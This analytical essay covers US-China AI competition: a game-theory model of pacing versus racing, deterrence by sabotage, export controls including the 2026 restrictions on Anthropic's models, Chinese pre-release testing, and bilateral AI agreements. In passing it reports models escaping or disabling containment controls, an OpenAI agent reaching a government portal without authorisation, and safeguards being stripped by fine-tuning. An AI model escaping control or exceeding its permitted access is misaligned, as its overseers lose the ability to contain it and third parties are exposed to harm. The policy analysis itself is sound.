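*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can keep changing how fast they develop AI. AI is harmless below a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle. This threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. While the leading company is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk grows with the leader's distance above it. The company that is behind adds no risk.

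In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader may go a chosen distance above the threshold but then stops. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up. If both are then above the threshold, they wait for safety research to reach their level, then advance together at the speed of that research. The leader stops because it would suffer from any disaster it caused, and because it expects its rival to stop too once they are level.

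Whether this can last depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate of disaster. They compare that rate with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Here *α* is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the companies race. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last but racing cannot, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by staying at the safety threshold for a while.

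If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the top speed of development, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of the top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing then requires only a fifth as much danger, because the companies give up less speed by staying safe. This gives rivals a reason to share safety research even if neither plans to slow down for the other's sake.

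In one example, the danger is 0.9, just below the upper cutoff of 1. If the rival will never slow down, the leader earns about 1.5% less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing at once, so it races. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down.

Pacing also fails if AI is already too far ahead of safety. Waiting for the safety threshold to catch up would then take so long, and expose the companies to so much danger, that the leader prefers to keep racing. This result is worrying because several models escaped or disabled the controls meant to contain them in 2026. Nobody has measured the threshold, but these incidents suggest that the most advanced models may already be above it.

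Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress for six months while safety research moves at half speed, it can build a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed development. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing holds only if the hidden period is short enough. When danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold no matter how long progress stays hidden.

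Some of this also applies to governments. A company in the model loses only its profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted the harm to everyone else. A government has more reason to count that harm. Governments may also mind a rival's progress more than companies do. If a state minds it almost as much as it values its own, *β* is close to *α* and the lower cutoff falls almost to zero. Pacing is then possible at nearly any level of danger, but racing is also possible unless the danger is above the upper cutoff, so states face a trust dilemma over a wide range of risks.

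Other differences make pacing harder for states. The race in the model never ends, so the leader earns more profit but never wins outright. A government that expected a decisive military advantage would have a stronger reason to keep racing. Pacing also requires the leader to let the follower catch up, which American chip controls are meant to prevent.

The model therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than the US and Chinese governments. For the governments, it supports the narrower conclusion that the one in the lead can have a selfish reason to slow down even without a treaty, provided it cares more about avoiding disaster than about staying ahead.

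### Restraint through threatened sabotage

A state may also hold back because it expects its rival to sabotage its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others with AI threatens them whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have reason to stop it. They could secretly spoil a training run, launch a cyberattack or bomb data centres. If each government expects this, neither has to trust the other to show restraint.

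If sabotage is likely enough to succeed, it can remove the temptation to race even in a prisoner's dilemma, as inspections do in the earlier example.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and think that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. To keep MAIM stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Katzke and Futerman describe much the same threat of attack but count it among the dangers of racing. They too think fear of such a conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement.

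The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues consider a preventive attack on a nuclear power unlikely for now, and they doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. They think a government might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But by then it might be too late for an attack to prevent a loss of control.

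*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Better computer security weakens both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Some measures that make AI safer could also make it harder to sabotage. For example, OpenAI may have made it harder for a frightened rival to stop its frontier training without force when it cut that training off from the internet.

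## What each government has given up for safety

In most models of an AI race, a state's willingness to hold back depends on how much it fears a disaster. Nobody can see that fear, but a government gives some evidence of it by doing things it probably would not have done if it cared only about power.

An expensive policy can still be poor evidence that a government cares about safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to care about safety or to care only about power. A government that cares only about power would restrict its rival's access to chips 90% of the time, and one that cares about safety would do so 60% of the time. After seeing such a restriction, the observer should think it only 40% likely that the government cares about safety. Now suppose the government also delays its own best model, which a safety-minded government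 would do 40% of the time and a power-seeking one 10% of the time. The estimate should then rise to about 73%.

### Chips for the rival

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, and the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), tightened the rules a year later. Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs lists another revision in April 2024. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), issued in the Biden administration's last days, revised the chip controls again and added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed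 models.

American chipmakers, above all Nvidia, lost sales because of these controls. American AI laboratories gained, because they could keep training as fast as before while their Chinese competitors had fewer chips. So the controls did not require American AI developers to give up any progress for safety.

The export controls may weaken the American position in the long run, because they have spurred China to make its own chips. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, Chan told Congress, and Chinese factories hoped to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Washington would have liked to avoid this side effect and did not accept it for the sake of safety.

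A government could restrict a rival's access to chips for safety reasons, either to keep careless actors from getting dangerous models or to gain time for its own safety work. Some American officials may have had this in mind. But a government that only wanted to win would also restrict chips, so the restrictions alone don't show a concern for safety.

President Trump's administration at first went further than Biden's. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump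 said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, in return for a 25% share.

In January, the Federal Register (2026) published BIS's terms for exporting H200s to China. Officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. Sellers had to show that the exports would not delay chips for American customers. They could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send 500,000 to China, a third of the two countries' combined supply. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

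An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment, but only to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the seller had stated. None of the conditions concerned how a buyer would test or supervise the AI it trained. Commerce could have asked Chinese developers to accept safety tests in return for the chips they wanted. Instead, it asked for protection of American supply, and justified the change by the need to maintain American "technological superiority."

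These relaxations suggest that Washington has goals besides winning, because a government that put its lead above everything else would be unlikely to sell its rival the main ingredient of more capable models. Lutnick's hope of making China dependent partly weakens this evidence, since dependence would also give the United States power. China has also ordered few H200s, so the United States has given up less of its lead than the rule allows, and it did so for revenue and influence rather than safety.

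### The November 2026 rule

Even in January, BIS kept its presumption against licences for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, but those companies could still rent American chips in other owners' data centres. BIS set out to end this on 16 November with a rule described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Chip exporters and data centres must now check whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Exporters also need licences to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

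BIS said openly that the rule was meant to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. CyberScoop connects the rule with growing worry about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design. That worry may have played a part, but other motives explain the timing better. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a department scrambling to look tough after stories that it had ignored chip smuggling. It adds that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology just before he meets Xi, and the two were about to meet in Shenzhen.

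The Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also formally cancelled Biden's worldwide licensing rule of January 2025, which the administration had never enforced, and exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that Lutnick received wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. He can therefore loosen the restrictions for a favoured buyer without writing a new rule, which makes the restrictions useful in trade talks.

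### Export controls on American models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier: Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected organisations working on cyberdefence. The company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable the models for all customers.

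Officials feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It also argued more broadly that no leading company could release anything if the government recalled models over findings this narrow.

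The administration gives a different account. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials had told it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details. FOX Business also reports that the government had described the release as the first test of Trump's June order on frontier models. That order was voluntary, but the company learned within days that officials had other ways to stop a release.

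The restrictions did not last long. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

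The White House applied a softer version of the same policy to OpenAI. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and officials cleared customers one by one, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but argued that keeping strong models from people who defend computer systems leaves critical infrastructure more exposed.

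Both companies lost sales. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The United States lost some trust abroad, where European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". The administration wants the world to adopt American AI, but it will now be harder to persuade other countries to rely on American models and give up Chinese ones, as MacCarthy (2026) points out in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*.

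A government interested only in power might have accepted this loss too, since any government would want to keep a powerful hacking tool from its enemies. US officials said they feared, among other things, misuse by Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies. The administration might also have welcomed a chance to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But officials had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, and they restricted OpenAI's American customers as well as its foreign ones. The two cases are fairly good evidence that the administration will give up some sales and influence to prevent misuse.

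Neither measure is evidence of a willingness to slow the race itself. Neither stopped a company from training its next model, although losing access to Fable and Mythos may have slowed Anthropic's foreign researchers a little. When the government cleared Mythos for its first users, a Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". He presented the episode as serving both aims without having to choose between them.

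### What Chinese developers must pass before release

China has asked more of its developers than the United States has, and for longer. Since August 2023, a company has needed the internet regulator's acceptance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator's standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 technical document that later became a national standard. A company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% of those acceptably.

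| Kind of risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, religion, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Stolen trade secrets, breach of copyright |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, health |
| Unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | Errors in medical advice |

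The last two risks are accidents of the kind AI safety addresses, and the ban on terrorist content may prevent some misuse. No item on the list covers a model that deceives its supervisors or escapes their control. Testers also check that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. The second limit shows that officials did not want developers to meet the censorship rules by making chatbots refuse legitimate questions too.

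Complying with these rules takes Chinese developers time and staff. It also reduces their training data, because they have to reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, and this could make a model slightly less capable. But models for internal use are exempt, so the rules mostly delay products.

China's government has also tried to limit the burden on companies. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that China does not want strict laws to harm companies' incentives to innovate. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, adds that some influential companies have successfully lobbied to change draft rules.

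A government that cared only about its strength against the United States probably would not have delayed chatbots to check their politics, because the delay does nothing to help China catch up. But a government that also wanted to protect the Party's hold on power at home would have. Beijing's willingness to accept the delay is therefore evidence mainly of how much it values political control.

Newer rules mix these aims with consumer protection. Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) describes a draft that would make companies remind users every two hours that they are talking to AI, and sooner if they show signs of depending on it too much. The draft also calls for security reviews and "core socialist values". Companies may lose some of their users' attention because of the reminders, but the reminders don't make their models less capable.

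MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt this review system to block models for safety reasons, whereas the United States had to improvise in June with export controls.

### Keeping the best Chinese models at home

In 2026, Beijing began to consider a step that would require a much greater sacrifice. Quartz (2026) reports that legal scholars at a meeting in May proposed sorting models by sensitivity. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source software, while more capable tools would go through security checks. The most powerful models would either stay inside China or remain unreleased. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published the proposal.

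By July, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new limits on foreign access to China's top AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They had also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. Officials had become more eager to protect Chinese AI because they feared that attackers could use Mythos, an American model, against Chinese systems. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted China to build a comparable model.

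In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when companies transferred the technology itself or installed it on servers abroad.

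China could lose a lot by imposing strict controls. Its open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's international presence in AI also strengthens its bid to lead in writing global rules. If foreign developers could no longer download the best Chinese models, some would turn to American ones.

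Beijing has not yet given up much for safety. In the same month as the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow, not that it has decided to. Webster (2026) had reached a similar view in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source but also called for security and control, and Webster thought the government had not decided how to balance them.

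Closing the models would prevent some misuse, because a company can cut off a criminal who uses its website but not one who has downloaded the weights. But a government with no interest in safety would also stop giving away its best technology once that technology was worth protecting. The exception for online access is consistent with either motive. A Chinese order to withhold a dangerous model from customers at home, as the legal scholars suggested for the top tier, would be stronger evidence of concern for safety.

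China has also given up some capability. Its authorities had long tolerated researchers using American models through foreign proxies. In 2026, according to MacCarthy, they told users to remove and avoid Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them allowed American surveillance. Researchers who obey lose a useful tool, but the government's aim was to protect China from spying, not to make AI safer.

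### Whether closing models makes anyone safer

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models may move the danger instead of reducing it. Most countries lack the hardware to train advanced models, so people who lose access to open ones may turn to smuggled chips or unsupervised providers. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

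Keeping more models closed might also achieve little if closed models are easy to corrupt. Researchers have removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for less than 20 cents by using the company's own service to train it on ten harmful examples.

A company can, however, respond to such an attack on a closed model by inspecting the training examples, rejecting the job and banning the customer. It can do none of this once it has published the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove the protections from an open-weight model. Gomes accepts that the benefits and dangers of open weights are inseparable, and wants safeguards built into the chips that run them.

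The reply is stronger for a model with a new and dangerous ability, because nobody can recall the model after release. Gomes has the better case for abilities that many open models already have, since a ban would mostly burden honest users. The evidence of smuggling and forbidden office software concerns different restrictions, so it shows that people evade rules but not that closing models would leave the world worse off. China would therefore gain the most safety by withholding only its most dangerous models. The gain would be smallest if a foreign company released an equally capable model a month later.

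### Public money for safety

Governments can also show their priorities in their budgets. In fiscal year 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI that year, roughly 180 times as much. Britain, with a much smaller AI industry, started its own safety effort with £100 million in 2023.

The comparison understates American spending on safety, because other agencies also test models and pay for research, and the Pentagon spends some of its money on making its systems reliable. No public total exists, but even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be a tiny fraction of the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Private investment determines how many new models government testers have to examine, though it is not government policy.

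China's nearest counterpart to the institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and laboratories and has no published budget. The Chinese government has disclosed more about its spending on growth. Chan cites a new $138 billion state venture capital fund whose main targets include robots and other physical uses of AI, though it also invests in other technologies.

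American testers also rely on the companies they test. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government a significant share of its computing power for testing and research, and technical staff to work with official evaluators. This probably improves the tests, but it lets a company decide how much to contribute to its own inspection.

Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a government could care about safety and still spend little on it. For the same reason, even a much larger budget would be weak evidence of concern, because a government that wanted only to win would also pay $10 million to learn what its own models and its rival's can do.

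### The acts compared

| Act | Cost to the country itself | Main purpose | Would a government that cared only about power do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–2026 | Chip sales, and a stronger Chinese chip industry later | Keep the lead | Yes |
| US sales of H20 and H200 chips | Some of its lead in computing power | Revenue and influence | Probably not |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nearly three weeks of sales, and trust abroad | Prevent misuse | Perhaps |
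| US limits on GPT-5.6 | Delayed sales | Prevent misuse | Perhaps |
| Chinese tests before release | Time and some training data | Mostly political control | Yes, to keep power at home |
| Proposed Chinese controls on model exports | Influence abroad, if enforced strictly | Security and control of technology | Yes, once its models were worth protecting |
| Public safety institutes | Up to $10 million in the US in 2024; unknown in China | Learn what models can do | Yes |

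None of these acts clearly sacrificed a government's own AI capability for safety. The American restrictions of June 2026 came closest, because officials gave up sales and influence to prevent misuse, but American laboratories kept the models and continued to build better ones. China's rules on training data may have made its developers' models somewhat less capable, but mostly to maintain political control. Neither government has ordered a developer to stop or slow the training of a more powerful model, which would be the hardest act to explain by a desire for power.

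## What the two governments have agreed with each other

In several models of the AI race, a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, so the two governments' promises to each other matter as much as what each has done alone. American and Chinese officials or leaders discussed AI six times between May 2024 and November 2026, but the two governments have not signed a treaty on it or published a joint text. Their accounts of the talks often differ.

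### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from four technology and planning agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

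Afterwards the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American chip controls. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the United States did not endorse. The two governments announced no joint project or rules. According to Geopolitechs, after Trump returned to office his administration was lukewarm about resuming the talks and dealt with China mostly over chips.

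Six months after Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima and formally declared, for the first time as leaders of the two countries, that people, not AI, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the declaration was not a formal agreement, and that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already thought sensible.

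The statement also covers only the decision to launch, not the information a leader bases it on. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of an attack still controls the decision in the sense the two leaders meant. A government would be most tempted to break the promise when it was losing a race or a war and feared that its leaders would be too slow to retaliate.

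### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

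American officials confirmed this only loosely, in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said that he wanted some but that they were hard to agree on with a competitor: "It does not really work that way too much."

Anthropic's Mythos model had given Beijing its own reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that Chinese officials at first suspected that the model was American hype. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis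 communication. She also expects China to push ahead with AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leapfrog the United States.

American specialists disagreed about what the dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements with some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking too much. They wanted experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side adopting a measure as a concession to the other.

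Their modest version is the easiest to start because each country benefits from better safety methods whatever its rival does. For the same reason, it cannot restrain a government that believes it gains by cutting back on safety. Only something closer to McGuire's proposal could, but China would have little reason to accept limits that fell more heavily on its own developers.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

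On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic and trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. At this meeting, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, which is true only if the Geneva talks are excluded.

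Assigning the AI talks to the trade negotiators had an advantage, since they meet often and have their presidents' authority. But it also put AI safety in the same talks as chip controls, which Xi badly wanted loosened that week. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping the two subjects separate and sending technical experts along with senior officials.

Neither government sounded ready for a safety deal in September. Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings fearmongering to help America, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 24 September, the day of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was. Hours later, Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep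 AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) calls these the leaders' first joint comments on warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The written results appeared over the next two days, and they match almost line by line.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
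| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if the two terms cover different systems, and Trump soon ordered a legal definition of super intelligence. If that definition covered only the most capable systems, Washington might think it didn't have to warn China about an accident with an ordinary model, while Beijing expected a warning.

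The texts also leave larger gaps. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's Foreign Ministry announced separately that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That memorandum could matter for AI because military commanders would probably be the first to hear of a military accident involving AI.

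### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit and three days after the new American chip restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The article mentions AI only where it reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention guardrails, military decisions or the dialogue announced in September.

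The Americans described more agreement. Trump spoke of joint guardrails but did not list any. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents them as something the leaders had agreed to establish. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. On the same day he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because Trump could accept an arrangement with Xi that he could change or drop himself and still refuse rules that other countries helped write.

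Bessent reported an agreement on military AI the next day in a television interview. Neither government has included it in a written statement. His wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, as AsiaOne quotes him. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the others might not.

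It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Ng reports that the new Board of Trade, which manages tariffs on less sensitive goods, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced it. By early December neither government had announced a similar meeting on AI. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise, but only with a few remarks in an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

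### What an incident channel does

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original hotline was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Egypt, Washington used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending were going to the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

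An AI channel would serve the same purpose. ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion by American software and had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. Washington could use the channel to explain that a company's agent had gone wrong, which systems it had reached and how the company was stopping it. China could then repair the damage instead of retaliating.

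How much the message would help depends on what is in it. Suppose China at first thinks it equally likely that Washington ordered the break-in or that it was an accident. After an accident, Washington would call 90% of the time. After an attack it had ordered, it would call and lie 60% of the time. The call alone should only lower China's estimate that it was an attack from 50% to 40%. Now suppose Washington sends records of how the agent escaped, which it would do after 80% of accidents but could fake convincingly after only 10% of attacks. The estimate then falls to about 11%. (The percentages are invented.)

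But such records would also show China what the agent can do and where its developer's security is weak. A government that is competing hard will want to send as little as possible. So the two governments can have a hotline while they compete, but the competition makes it less useful.

The channel also depends on governments finding out about accidents. American officials learn of many incidents only because companies disclose them voluntarily or under state law. In November, China was still only planning to make developers report accidents. Each government must also answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

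Rivals can want a channel despite all this because it helps them avoid an accidental war, which would hurt both, without slowing either side's research. This holds in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. The agreement to create a channel is therefore very weak evidence of whether the two governments would also accept limits on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles for years after they installed their hotline.

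### What the agreements would stop

A simple way to grade these understandings is to ask what each would oblige a state to stop doing.

| Understanding | Form | What a state must stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Two separate accounts | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Affirmation by both presidents | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese announcement, American interviews | Nothing |
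| New York, September 2026 | American proposal | Nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two matching texts | Nothing, though it may have to report some incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Perhaps starting major military operations without a human |

The nuclear statement has the clearest content, but it rules out something that neither government is known to have wanted to do, and Washington had already adopted the same policy in 2022. The military understanding could constrain them more, because a side that waits for human approval before using its weapons may lose to one that doesn't. But a general who approves an operation at the start and leaves the rest to machines has arguably been "involved". Nobody could tell whether a state had broken the understanding without a written text specifying how closely a human must supervise.

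Even if both governments kept every promise in the table, neither country would have to stop or delay training or releasing a more powerful model.

### Whether such thin agreements matter

There are good reasons to dismiss the two governments' agreements on AI. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American president changed. The governments then agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, announced it again in September and had reported no formal meeting by December. Agreeing to hold talks is an easy way for leaders to seem responsible. The governments did more on trade in the same six months: they set up a board, agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and announced the board's first meeting.

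Defenders of small steps reply that such steps make later ones possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". MacCarthy and Schonander concede that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the talks once the two sides have built some trust.

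Nuclear history partly supports this view. The hotline agreement of June 1963 came less than two months before a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In 1971 the superpowers promised to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they agreed to their first missile limits.

The small steps came first, but that does not show that they led to the large ones. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and fear after the Cuban missile crisis pushed leaders towards both the ban and the hotline. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's by satellite. The United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI, and the US government wants to keep its lead rather than accept rough equality.

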